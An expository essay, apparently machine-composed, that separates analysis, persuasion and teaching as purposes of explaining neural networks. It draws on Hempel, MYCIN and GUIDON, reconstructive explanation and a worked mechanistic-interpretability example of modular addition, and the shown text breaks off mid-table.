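# Three Kinds of Explanation for Neural Networks: Analysis, Persuasion and Teaching

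## Three requests for an explanation of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a chess position, into an output through many multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs on a collection of examples are close to the right answers. Neural networks now read X-rays, write text and play chess better than any person, and the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions often want an explanation. Researchers in two overlapping fields, interpretability and explainable AI, try to provide one.

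A request for an explanation does not always make clear what the person wants. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, call "explanation" a suitcase word, one that different people use to mean different things. Three purposes in particular are easy to confuse. *Analysis* is meant to show how a network produces its outputs. *Persuasion* is meant to get a user to accept a particular decision or answer. *Teaching* is meant to enable a person to solve a problem class without the network. A *problem class* is a set of problems that one method solves, including problems the learner has not met yet. "Persuasion" is a neutral term here. A surgeon who shows a patient the scan before recommending an operation is persuading the patient, and may well be right to do so.

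### Weights, activations and training

A network contains *weights*, which are fixed after training, and *activations*, which are intermediate results it computes for each input. The smallest useful example has two weights. It multiplies the input by w₁ to get the activation of a single hidden unit ("hidden" because it lies between input and output), then multiplies that activation by w₂ to get the output.

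Suppose the task is to multiply by six, and the only training example pairs the input 1 with the right answer 6. If the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. The training procedure calculates how fast the error would shrink if each weight grew a little, then changes each weight in proportion to that rate. One step of ordinary gradient descent (on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1) takes w₁ to 1.8 and w₂ to 2.4, which raises the output to 4.32. The next step raises it to about 5.95.

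Large networks have billions of weights in many layers, with a simple non-linear operation between layers. Without these operations, the layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication. The idea of training is the same as for small networks. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes how developers usually check the result. They hold back part of the data from training as a test set and count the network a success if it is accurate on that set. This check covers only outputs, so it does not favor networks whose weights a person could understand.

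The weights explain everything in the sense that anyone with the full list and enough time could calculate every output by hand, but they would have no better idea why the network produced those outputs. Different weights can also produce the same outputs. The toy network works equally well with weights 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 6 and 1. For the input 1, the hidden activation is 2, 1 or 6 respectively, while the output is always 6.

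Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how far this freedom goes. They study two-layer networks without the non-linear operation, for which they can write down every setting of the weights that solves a task. In one example the network has to place items in a hierarchy, and they pick by hand a solution in which the hidden activations of the items form the shape of an elephant, which has nothing to do with the hierarchy. But if the weights must also be as small as possible, the training data alone determine the pattern of similarities among the hidden activations. Networks that must keep working when noise disturbs their weights also lose much of the freedom. So hidden activations are not always arbitrary, and the outputs alone are not enough to tell whether they are.

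### One chess move

In a constructed example, a chess network receives a position as a list of numbers that records which piece stands on which square, and it outputs a score for every legal move. Black is to move. White has castled queenside, and a white knight on c3 shields the king and guards the pawn on e4. The highest-scoring move looks like a blunder. Black's rook takes the knight and a white pawn then takes the rook, so Black loses a piece usually counted as worth five pawns in exchange for one worth three.

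*How did the network arrive at this move?* An engineer might find a group of hidden units that are strongly active whenever an attacker can break up the pawns in front of a king. The engineer might then set those activations to their values in a quiet position and show that another move gets the top score. This explanation is an analysis, and it would answer the question equally well if the rook capture were a mistake.

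A good answer to "Why should I play it?" is about the position. After the exchange, the pawn on e4 has lost its defender, so Black's knight takes it, and White's king sits behind broken pawns. One could add that the network's sacrifices in similar positions have nearly always worked. This kind of answer is persuasion, and it can succeed without mentioning hidden units.

*How do I play such positions?* A coach would explain when to consider the sacrifice, what it needs to work and what spoils it, then set a dozen new positions for the player to try with the computer off. This is teaching, which researchers have tried with chess grandmasters as the pupils. The coach's rules may be good even if they differ from anything the network computes. The engineer may know the hidden units thoroughly and still play chess badly. A player convinced by the variations may win this game but not know what to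 do in the next one.

### Two meanings of "why"

Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) separates two of these requests by distinguishing two uses of the word "why". Someone who asks why the planets move in ellipses accepts that they do and wants to know how this comes about. Hempel calls this an explanation-seeking question. A listener who is told that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, or that Plato would have disliked Stravinsky's music, may ask why that should be so because they have not accepted the statement and want evidence for it. Hempel calls this a reason-seeking, or epistemic, question, and proposes a clearer wording, "What reasons are there for believing that p?"

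In a request for analysis, p is "the network gave its highest score to the rook capture". Nobody doubts this, since the score is on the screen. In a request for persuasion, p is "the rook capture is the best move", which the player doubts. So Hempel's distinction separates analysis from persuasion, and the two requests also concern different statements.

Hempel argues that any adequate explanation of why p is the case also gives grounds for believing p. The reverse does not hold. For example, a set of measurements may strongly support the claim that the electrical resistance of metals increases with temperature without explaining why it does. A full account of the network's hidden units gives the player grounds for believing that the network chose the rook capture. On its own, it gives no grounds for believing that the capture is good, because that is a different statement. The player would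 need a further premise, such as the network's record or evidence that those hidden units respond to something that matters in chess.

Hempel deliberately leaves teaching out of the scheme. He holds that a theory of scientific explanation need not cover uses of "explain" such as explaining how to bake Sacher torte or how to repair a radio. Complaining of such omissions, he writes, is like objecting that a definition of mathematical proof does not fit "86 proof Scotch". The omission is reasonable, because the answer to "How do I play such positions?" is a method, and the question contains no statement p to account for or support.

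Hempel also wants a concept of explanation that refers to no particular person, like the concept of proof in logic. He grants that explaining something *to* a person is a relative matter. An argument that fully satisfies a beginner in geometry may be no proof at all for a mathematician, whose own proof may mean nothing to the beginner. Of the three kinds of explanation, only analysis can aim at Hempel's standard, at least in part, because whether a description fits the network does not depend on who reads it. Whether persuasion or teaching succeeds depends on its effect on the audience.

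Other lists of requests are longer. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) adopts one from Cross and Roelofsen, in which a person who asks "why" may be requesting causal factors, a justification, a purpose, a motive or a function. A list from engineers of explanation software also includes teaching. In *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*, Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008) use five goals: transparency (how the system reached its answer), justification (why the answer is good), learning (about the subject itself), the relevance of a question the system asks its user, and the meaning of concepts. Their program, CREEK, handled new situations on a hospital ward by matching them with stored ones. When it matched a situation at 10:02 with one at 10:40, it met the transparency goal by displaying the features they shared. For justification, it displayed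 the calculation that rated these times as 95% similar, given that times in its data ran from 09:50 to 16:10. This is a weak justification, because it still describes the program's own arithmetic. CREEK did not support learning at all. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues regarded that goal as mainly a matter for tutoring programs, reasoning that it concerns the user's interest in the real world and not the system's behavior.

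### The task, the network and the errors

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, supply notation that makes the difference between the three purposes more exact. For any input x, the *task function* f gives the correct answer f(x), and the *model function* g gives the network's answer g(x). *Model error*, z, records whether they differ:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and z(x) = 0 if f(x) = g(x).

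Chen and colleagues picture this as a plane of points in two categories. A dashed line marks the true border between the categories, and a solid line marks the network's border. The network misclassifies the points between the lines.

To simplify the chess case, suppose that the rook sacrifice is sound exactly when at least three black pieces can join the attack on White's king, and that the network labels it sound whenever at least two can. Real chess is much messier than this.

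| Attacking pieces | Truth, f | Network, g | Error, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | unsound | unsound | 0 |
| Two | unsound | sound | 1 |
| Three or more | sound | sound | 0 |

Analysis concerns g, the network's rule. A person who has grasped it says "sound" at two pieces, which matches the network's answer but is wrong in chess. Teaching concerns f, so the pupil has to learn that the correct threshold is three pieces. A user who wants to know when to accept the network's verdict needs z. The ideal user accepts the verdict at one piece and at three, and rejects it at two. Accepting the network's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong is usually called *appropriate reliance*.

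Bare persuasion doesn't require such discrimination. An explanation persuades if it gets the player to accept "sound" at two pieces, and that may not take much. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by Langer that people are satisfied with "placebic" information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation, and they warn of systems that become trusted without being trustworthy. Well-founded persuasion, by contrast, raises acceptance where z is 0 and lowers it where z is 1.

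z and f are different pieces of knowledge, but the difference is hard to see when there are only two categories. A person who knows the network's answer and whether it is wrong can then work out the truth, because if one label is wrong the other is right. In a chess position with thirty legal moves and a single best one, a player who is reliably warned that the network has chosen badly still has to find the best move among the other twenty-nine.

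The experiments can be grouped by the same three functions. Chen and colleagues identified 32 papers that tested machine explanations on people with quantitative measures, and report that every behavioral measure of understanding they know of relates to f, g or z. Some researchers ask participants to guess the network's output, or to alter an input until the output changes. These tasks measure understanding of g, and a person's ability to guess the output is called *simulatability*. Other researchers record when participants follow the network and when they overrule it, which reflects their understanding of z. The most common measure is the accuracy of people's final decisions when they can see the network's answer and its explanation. Chen and colleagues assign this measure to f.

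Joint accuracy is a poor measure of teaching, though, because the participant can copy the network's answer from the screen. A pupil has to manage without the network, so a better measure is a *transfer test*, which gives the pupil new problems to solve alone after a period of instruction. Chen and colleagues also use the notation in theorems about which of the three functions an explanation can help a person understand.

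### Same answers, different mechanism

Chen and colleagues count understanding the mechanism behind a network's predictions, such as which features matter most, as part of understanding g. This causes few problems in experiments on how well people predict outputs. But g only pairs inputs with answers, and networks with the same g can compute it in different ways, as the toy network with weights 2 and 3 and the one with weights 1 and 6 do.

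Trained networks show the same thing. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry their activations forward, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which hidden units carried the running answer, the researchers ran a network on two sequences, copied the activations of some units from the second run into the first, and let the network continue. If the output then followed the second sequence, the copied units were enough to carry the answer. The smallest set of units that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Some of that spread is due to the cut-off, since a network whose best pair succeeds 89% of the time is counted as needing three units.

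A second example from He and colleagues does not depend on any cut-off. They built two networks of noisy units, one with loops and one a plain chain. At the moment of response, the two networks' outputs depend on the input in exactly the same way, so an experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that moment cannot tell them apart, however many trials they run. If the experimenter can also read one internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to identify the network with odds of twenty to one.

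A person could predict every output of a network without knowing how it works, so analysis needs a standard other than prediction. Researchers call this standard *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes. It is different from *plausibility*, the degree to which an explanation seems right to its reader, because a false explanation can still be very plausible.

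An explanation can be faithful to the network and still fail to persuade or teach, as a medical example from Gilpin and colleagues shows. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, may highlight the hospital's name on a cancer scan. The network has learned to use where the scan was taken. The map succeeds as analysis because it is true of the network, but it gives a doctor deciding whether to accept the diagnosis a reason for doubt. A student who learned to diagnose this way would not be able to diagnose scans from other hospitals.

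*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) says that explainable AI methods by default explain the model and not the world, and that words like "reasons" and "decision factors" lead people to mistake one for the other. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that the gap between explaining the model and explaining the world remains even if the network never errs and the explanation of it is perfect. Researchers establish reliability by comparing outputs with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither comparison tests how the phenomenon itself works. Oh and Jin are concerned with scientific discovery, which seeks the causal structure of the world. Teaching requires less, because a pupil needs a method that gives right answers and that a person can carry out, whatever the underlying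 causes may be.

### What people write when asked to explain

Researchers in natural language processing often collect explanations from people to train networks on them or judge machine explanations against them. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) sorts these human explanations into three types.

In one of Tan's examples, the task is to decide whether a text supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. One sentence of the text introduces the album, and the next gives a release date of July 1, 1997 for "it". A *proximal mechanism* spells out the inference: "it" refers to the album, and the date is its release date, so the album came out in 1997. *Evidence* only points to the two sentences. Tan illustrates the third type, *procedure*, with a different task, deciding from a news item about "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen" whether the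 two are married. The procedure is to check whether the words "and his wife" appear between the two names.

A procedure comes closest to teaching, because a person can apply the rule to new sentences at once. Tan notes that psychologists do not count instructions as explanations, and quotes Keil's remark that someone may know how to operate a cash machine without understanding how it works. Instructions of this kind are teaching without analysis, and they are enough for someone who only wants to use the machine. But a procedure teaches only as far as it covers the problem class. The marriage rule misses "Gisele Bündchen married Tom Brady", and it would wrongly pair Brady with Ann Lee in "Tom Brady and his wife's lawyer, Ann Lee".

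Evidence is often enough to persuade a reader, who can check the answer against the two album sentences. But evidence alone does not explain, as Tan says, because it leaves out how the sentences lead to the label, and a reader who cannot see that link will stay unpersuaded. The instructions given to the writers also matter. One research team asked for persuasion by having people mark the words in a review that would tell someone to see the film. Another asked for all words that reflect the sentiment, which is not a request for persuasion.

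The proximal mechanism here describes how a person gets from the text to the label, so its name, which suggests analysis of the network, is misleading. A network may give the right label because "1997" and the album's title occur close together, in which case the passage about what "it" refers to, however sensible, is false as an account of the network. The explanation works well as persuasion and goes partway to teaching, since other problems of this sort also require tracing a pronoun to its noun. To count as analysis, it would need support from experiments on the network's activations.

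Tan also distinguishes between two sources of correct labels, a distinction that matters for all three types. For some tasks, the labels come from people, who can at least try to say how they chose them. For others, such as predicting the popularity of a tweet or the effect of a medical treatment, the labels come from the world, and a model may find patterns that no person has recognized. A chess network stronger than every human player is arguably in the same position. A pupil would gain most from an explanation in these cases, where no expert can write one down.

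Who is asking partly indicates what they want. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger may need to hear that the car was saving a life, and a court wants to know who is liable (a question that draws on analysis but is not one of the three requests). According to Chen and colleagues, doctors, judges and loan officers are mainly concerned with f, since they have to get the decision right. Loan applicants and defendants may care most about z, because an error is grounds for appeal. Developers want z so that they can change g, and auditors ask whether g and z comply with the law. These are only tendencies, since a radiologist may want to check one diagnosis and, later the same day, learn to spot that kind of tumor unaided. The audiences given below are therefore just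 the usual ones.

| | Analysis | Persuasion | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | How did the network arrive at this output? | Why should I accept this answer? | How do I solve problems of this sort? |
| **Object** | The model function g and the mechanism that computes it | Model error z on the input at hand, if the persuasion is well-founded | The task function f across a problem class |
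| **Usual audience** | Developers, researchers, auditors | Users who must act on an answer, people whom a decision affects | Students, practitioners who want the skill themselves |
| **Test of adequacy** | Faithfulness: interventions inside the network have the effects that the explanation predicts | Appropriate reliance: users accept right answers and reject wrong ones | Transfer test: learners solve new problems without the network |
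| **Typical failure** | A plausible account of a computation that the network does not perform | Users accept wrong answers as readily as right ones | Learners follow every worked answer and cannot solve the next problem alone |

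## Why a medical program that could give advice could not teach

The conflict between the three purposes appeared early, in medical advice programs of the 1970s and 1980s. Unlike neural networks, which are trained, these programs consisted of rules that people wrote by hand and doctors could read. The best known is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built to identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and recommend antibiotics. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis* (Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan, 1979) reports two formal evaluations in which MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis and bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) about as competently as Stanford's infectious disease faculty.

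MYCIN could also show the steps behind its advice. Because its results were expert-level and its reasoning was readable, it seemed well suited to teaching, and its builders tried to use it that way.

### Replaying the rules

By 1979 MYCIN had about 450 rules, which its builders had worked out with physicians over four years. Each rule has conditions and a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives this example: if the gram stain of an organism is negative and its shape is round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The gram stain is a laboratory dye test that divides bacteria into two groups. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, the rule author's rating of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

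The program works backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it collects the rules that draw conclusions about identity and makes their conditions its next goals. It repeats this until it needs a fact that no rule can supply, and then it prints a question for the doctor. It also stores every goal, every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded.

The doctor can read this record with two commands, WHY and HOW. In an example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN asks its fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by the rule it is working on. The organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not start in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that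 normally live in the body. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one goal and shows that another rule needs the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down, so if the doctor types HOW about the oxygen finding, MYCIN prints the rule that produced it. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

### Four jobs for an explanation

Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, list four functions of explanation in a medical advice program. Explanations let the builders examine the program's reasoning when errors arise, assure users that the reasoning is logical, may persuade them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and can educate them where their knowledge is weak. The first function is analysis, the next two are persuasion, and the last is teaching.

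Wallis and Shortliffe state their requirements for all four functions together, but each function requires something different. A builder looking for a mistake needs to see the reasoning the program actually used, including any bad rules. A user who wants assurance needs steps that are understandable and "seem logical" at their level of expertise. Wallis and Shortliffe accept that the program need not approach the problem as an expert would.

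An explanation of unexpected advice must address what is surprising about it. For *Pseudomonas* in the blood, MYCIN's first choices were all pairs of drugs, and a doctor might well wonder why one drug would not do. The two drugs strengthen each other's effect in serious infections, but MYCIN's rule omits this because the program can pick the right pair without it. A student would also need this reason, put in terms the student already understands.

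Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype to address that last requirement. They rated every concept in a causal chain for complexity and importance, and let users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. One chain of seven links leads from hyperparathyroidism, a disorder of the parathyroid glands, to kidney stones. A user at level 3 who asked about the connection got two links: the disorder raises the level of calcium in the blood, and this causes stones. At level 6 the answer had five, including the breakdown of bone and the rise of calcium in the urine. Both answers leave out steps but are consistent with the program's chain, and the program could not give a reason that the chain didn't contain.

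### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey, a graduate student, joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. By April he had written an essay on why one of its simplest rules was so difficult to understand, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). The rule concerns tetracycline, an antibiotic:

*If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline.*

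Clancey knew what all the words meant and still could not see why the rule was correct.

Suppose MYCIN prompts the doctor for a child's age and the doctor types WHY. The trace can show the rule that uses the age to rule out a drug, and the goal that the rule serves, which is to choose a drug. This is a complete record of the program's reasoning, because the program took no steps between reading the age and ruling out the drug.

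A student still lacks everything that connects the two halves of the rule. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, fills in the chain:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug settles in growing bones → the teeth discolor → this is an undesirable change to the body → don't give tetracycline

These steps make the rule easier to remember and show when to break it. A fatal infection is worse than stained teeth, so a doctor who knows the rule's purpose may have to prescribe tetracycline to a six-year-old anyway. A student who knows only the rule cannot recognize that case. In the notation of task function and model function, the rule agrees with f on ordinary patients but can differ from it on unusual ones, and its wording doesn't show where.

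When Clancey's group asked the physicians who supplied the rules to justify them, many could not, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they normally took, even though they believed and followed the rules. Clancey's explanation is that the intermediate steps are the same from one patient to the next, so physicians don't need to go through them each time. If that is right, the problem isn't limited to computers, and even a perfect recording of an expert's thinking could leave a student just as puzzled.

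The missing reason could be useful even if it were false. Teachers have long told medical students to think of "bacteria eating glucose", which helps them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis, as opposed to viral or fungal. Clancey writes that biological research has discredited this explanation, but it is still a good mnemonic. It would presumably mislead a student who tried to deduce anything else from it.

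### GUIDON

Clancey then built a tutor, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (1979), he describes MYCIN alone as a passive teacher, because a student would have to type an exhaustive series of questions to uncover all its lines of reasoning. GUIDON left MYCIN's medical rules unchanged and added 200 tutoring rules for deciding when to quiz the student, give a hint or move on.

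The student played the consulting physician. GUIDON described a patient, the student asked for more facts and proposed causes, and GUIDON compared the student's questions and proposals with what MYCIN had done on the same case. In one session the student suggested three organisms, including *Pseudomonas*. GUIDON confirmed *Pseudomonas*, citing the patient's serious burns, then asked which facts were evidence for two other bacteria the student had missed.

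Clancey's standard for success was close to a transfer test. He asked whether students given novel, difficult cases would look for the relevant data and draw appropriate conclusions. However, he judged GUIDON by closely studying the rules and how the tutoring worked, not by students' scores. His evidence about what the rules contain is strong, because anyone can look at a rule and see that the reason for it is missing, but it does not show how much a class would have learned from them.

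He sorted what was missing into three kinds of knowledge. *Support* is the justification of a rule, like the chain from tetracycline to stained teeth. GUIDON had some notes of this sort. For the burn rule, a physician supplied a note explaining that a burn is sterile at first and that gram-negative bacteria dominate it by the third day. But the notes were stored text. MYCIN did not encode how the concepts in a rule fit together, so GUIDON could not work out a justification itself.

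*Strategy* is the plan for what to consider first. One MYCIN rule links alcoholism to certain bacteria. Its conditions include, in this order, that the infection is meningitis, that it is bacterial, and that the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition comes before the alcoholism condition so that the program won't ask about a child's drinking. Meningitis comes before bacterial meningitis because the rule's author was narrowing the diagnosis from the general to the specific. MYCIN's behavior follows both policies, but neither is written down, so WHY cannot retrieve them.

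Some of the order in which MYCIN asks questions has no medical reason behind it. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal by number, and the numbers reflect when somebody entered the rules. In one consultation it asks about crowded housing, then alcohol, then hospital infection, and later burns. A student who asks why alcohol came before burns could get a completely faithful answer, that the alcohol rule has a lower number, and learn no medicine from it. MYCIN can run through every rule, but a person needs a plan, and Clancey insists that a teacher must teach a strategy "that a human can follow".

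*Structure* is the system of categories that connects a strategy to the right rules. Someone who can't tell which causes are common can't follow the strategy "consider common causes before unusual ones." MYCIN's knowledge base does not state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Southwick's (1991) review of the field, *Explaining reasoning*, uses a car to compare trace, strategic and "deep" explanations. In the example, a program concludes that a clogged fuel filter stopped the engine. A trace lists the spluttering that the driver reported and the rule linking it to the filter. A strategic explanation is that there are three engine subsystems to check, and the symptoms made the fuel system the best place to start. A deep explanation, which draws on support knowledge, is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. An apprentice mechanic could get by without the trace but would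 badly need the strategic and deep explanations.

GUIDON also represented what a student knew as a subset of MYCIN's rules, a limitation that better medical knowledge alone would not have removed. As Clancey and colleagues concede, it could not detect a false rule that a student had made up. It also could not follow a student who reasoned correctly in different terms, for example by thinking of "infants" where MYCIN used an exact age.

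Looking back in 1993, Clancey would instead have started by giving students MYCIN itself and showing them what it could do. He would then have challenged them to find new cases from the clinic that it got wrong and explain why it failed. That exercise is about model error, z, and to do it well, students would have to learn some medicine that is not in the program.

### Making the trace worth reading

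Clancey's remedy at the time was to rebuild the reasoner. Its successor, NEOMYCIN, keeps the rules for diagnostic strategy, called *metarules*, separate from the medical facts. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, count 74 metarules, organized into 30 tasks, and none mentions medicine. One of them, in effect, has the program ask for a further fact if it would characterize the finding just reported.

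When a patient reports a headache, NEOMYCIN asks how severe it is. If the user types WHY, the program explains that it is trying to characterize the information just obtained, and that severity is a characterizing feature of headache. A further command prints the same explanation without mentioning headache. A student could apply this abstract version to a patient with a different complaint.

These explanations are still traces, because the metarules that NEOMYCIN prints are the ones that control it. Its builders had left some of the control in ordinary program code, and the explanations had gaps there until they rewrote that code as metarules too. NEOMYCIN's explanations became more useful for teaching and stayed faithful because its builders changed how the program reasons but kept much the same method of reporting it.

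Clancey's group needed many hours with the original rule authors to work out what each condition was for, and the result was still incomplete. Trials of the explanations suggested that people have to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate the strategy. When Clancey compared several programs of the period, including NEOMYCIN, he found that none represented support knowledge.

XPLAIN, a program by William Swartout, did address support. As Southwick describes it, XPLAIN wrote the advice program from stated facts and principles of the subject and recorded which principle led to which step. That record therefore contained the reasons a student would want. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the resulting explanations excellent but thinks they best suited the engineers who build such systems.

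### A second line of thought for the reader

Michael Wick and William Thompson, by contrast, left the reasoner unchanged. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), they argue that an effective explanation often has to reorganize the reasoning substantially and bring in additional knowledge of the subject. They object there, and again in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), that existing explanations are little more than traces of detailed steps, which help the engineers who maintain a system far more than the people who use it.

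Their alternative separates the *line of reasoning*, which the program followed to its answer, from the *line of explanation*, which a second process builds afterward. This process takes some elements of the original reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, using whatever else it has available. Wick writes that if the program's own strategy is too complicated for a certain user, the explanation can substitute one that is easier to understand.

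Wick defends this by comparison with human experts, who don't remember many of the details of how they solved a problem and, when asked, piece together an account from partial memories and other sources such as textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom to reconstruct may be part of why human explanations are so good. The comparison supports the claim that such accounts are helpful, but it also implies that experts' accounts of their own thinking are unreliable as analysis.

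A small program of Clancey's restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as stages of an infection: bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply there and cause symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defenses. This is much closer to what a medical student wants than a rule number and a certainty factor. But MYCIN's diagnosis involved no reasoning about how organisms reach the lungs. The passage explains why the rule is reasonable, and a reader could easily mistake it for an account of how the program reached its diagnosis.

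The danger is clearest when the program's reasoning is wrong. In a hypothetical case, a typing error makes the alcoholism rule apply to every adult. A trace would show that the program used the faulty rule, and a builder could fix it. A reconstructive explainer would start from the conclusion and the patient's records, and might well find another plausible medical argument for the same bacteria. The user would then read that argument without seeing the error. If the answer was wrong, the argument might make the user more likely to accept it.

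Wick sees a possible benefit in the same situation. If a separate process tries to justify a rule and fails, the failure may expose an exception that nobody had noticed. A reconstruction can then work as a second opinion, which does carry information about z. This works only if the explainer's knowledge is reasonably independent of the reasoner's and the explainer can report that it found no good argument.

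Southwick thinks an explanation can be less than strictly true as long as it is useful within the listener's own picture of the subject. Teachers, for example, explain everyday observations to children by centrifugal force, which physicists do not count as a true force. Southwick considers giving a program two stores of knowledge, one for reasoning efficiently and one for explaining in the user's concepts. But he warns that an explanation may leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He would judge explanations by whether users can act on the conclusion or reject it, which is close to a test of appropriate reliance.

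### What changes with a neural network

When a user typed WHY, MYCIN printed an English translation of the rule it was executing, so its builders never had to ask whether a trace was faithful. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that each response covered only part of the reasoning, but that part was accurate, and a persistent user could display the rest.

Like MYCIN's trace, a neural network's weights and activations are a complete record, but they record only arithmetic. Nobody assigned the hidden units meanings such as "bacterial" or "over 17". Any account of a network in such words is therefore closer to Wick and Thompson's line of explanation than to MYCIN's trace, at least until someone has tested it by experiments on the activations. Clancey's group could also ask the physicians what a puzzling condition in a rule was for, but a network that learned from examples has no rule authors to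 consult.

The lesson of the tetracycline rule also applies to neural networks. If researchers translated a network into rules as readable as MYCIN's, and proved the translation exact, a student could read that the network excludes tetracycline for children under eight. The student would still have to learn from another source that the drug can stain developing teeth.

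## Analysis: explaining how the network works

An analysis of a network is a claim about the steps that lead from input to output and which internal parts carry out each step. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call the steps the "what" and their locations in the network the "where". In their example of a network that recognizes rectangles, some units detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final component checks that there are four right angles. Researchers who look for such explanations call their field *mechanistic interpretability*.

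If an explanation gives a procedure but not its location in the network, it may only describe the task. "It checks for four sides and four right angles" matches the definition of a rectangle, but a network could sort the same pictures correctly in some other way. Correctly predicting the outputs doesn't show that the network uses the procedure either, since networks with different mechanisms can give identical answers.

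In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. The goal of analysis is explanatory faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require that the explanation refer to things that exist inside the network, trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and make predictions that could turn out false.

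### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known complete example concerns addition modulo a number p, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 is 13, which leaves a remainder of 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this with p = 113. Transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, have attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and layers of ordinary hidden units. This one had a single layer of each, with 512 hidden units. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorized the training pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training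 data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had not trained on.

From then on, the task function f and the model function g were practically the same, so anyone could predict the network's answers by adding the numbers and keeping the remainder. But that description is equally true of a pocket calculator, so it doesn't explain how the network works.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network used the following procedure.

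1. Turn each number into an angle. For a whole number k, which they call a frequency, the number a becomes the point on a circle with coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p).
2. Add the two angles, using the school formulas cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Give every candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer.
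4. Repeat for several frequencies and add up the scores. The candidate with the highest total wins.

Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4. Each unit is a seventh of a circle, about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas in step 2 then give

(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 and (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97.

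The point (−0.22, 0.97) represents the number 2. The calculation never subtracts 7 from 9, because going once round the circle has the same effect. The scores for k = 1 and two other frequencies are as follows.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
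| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

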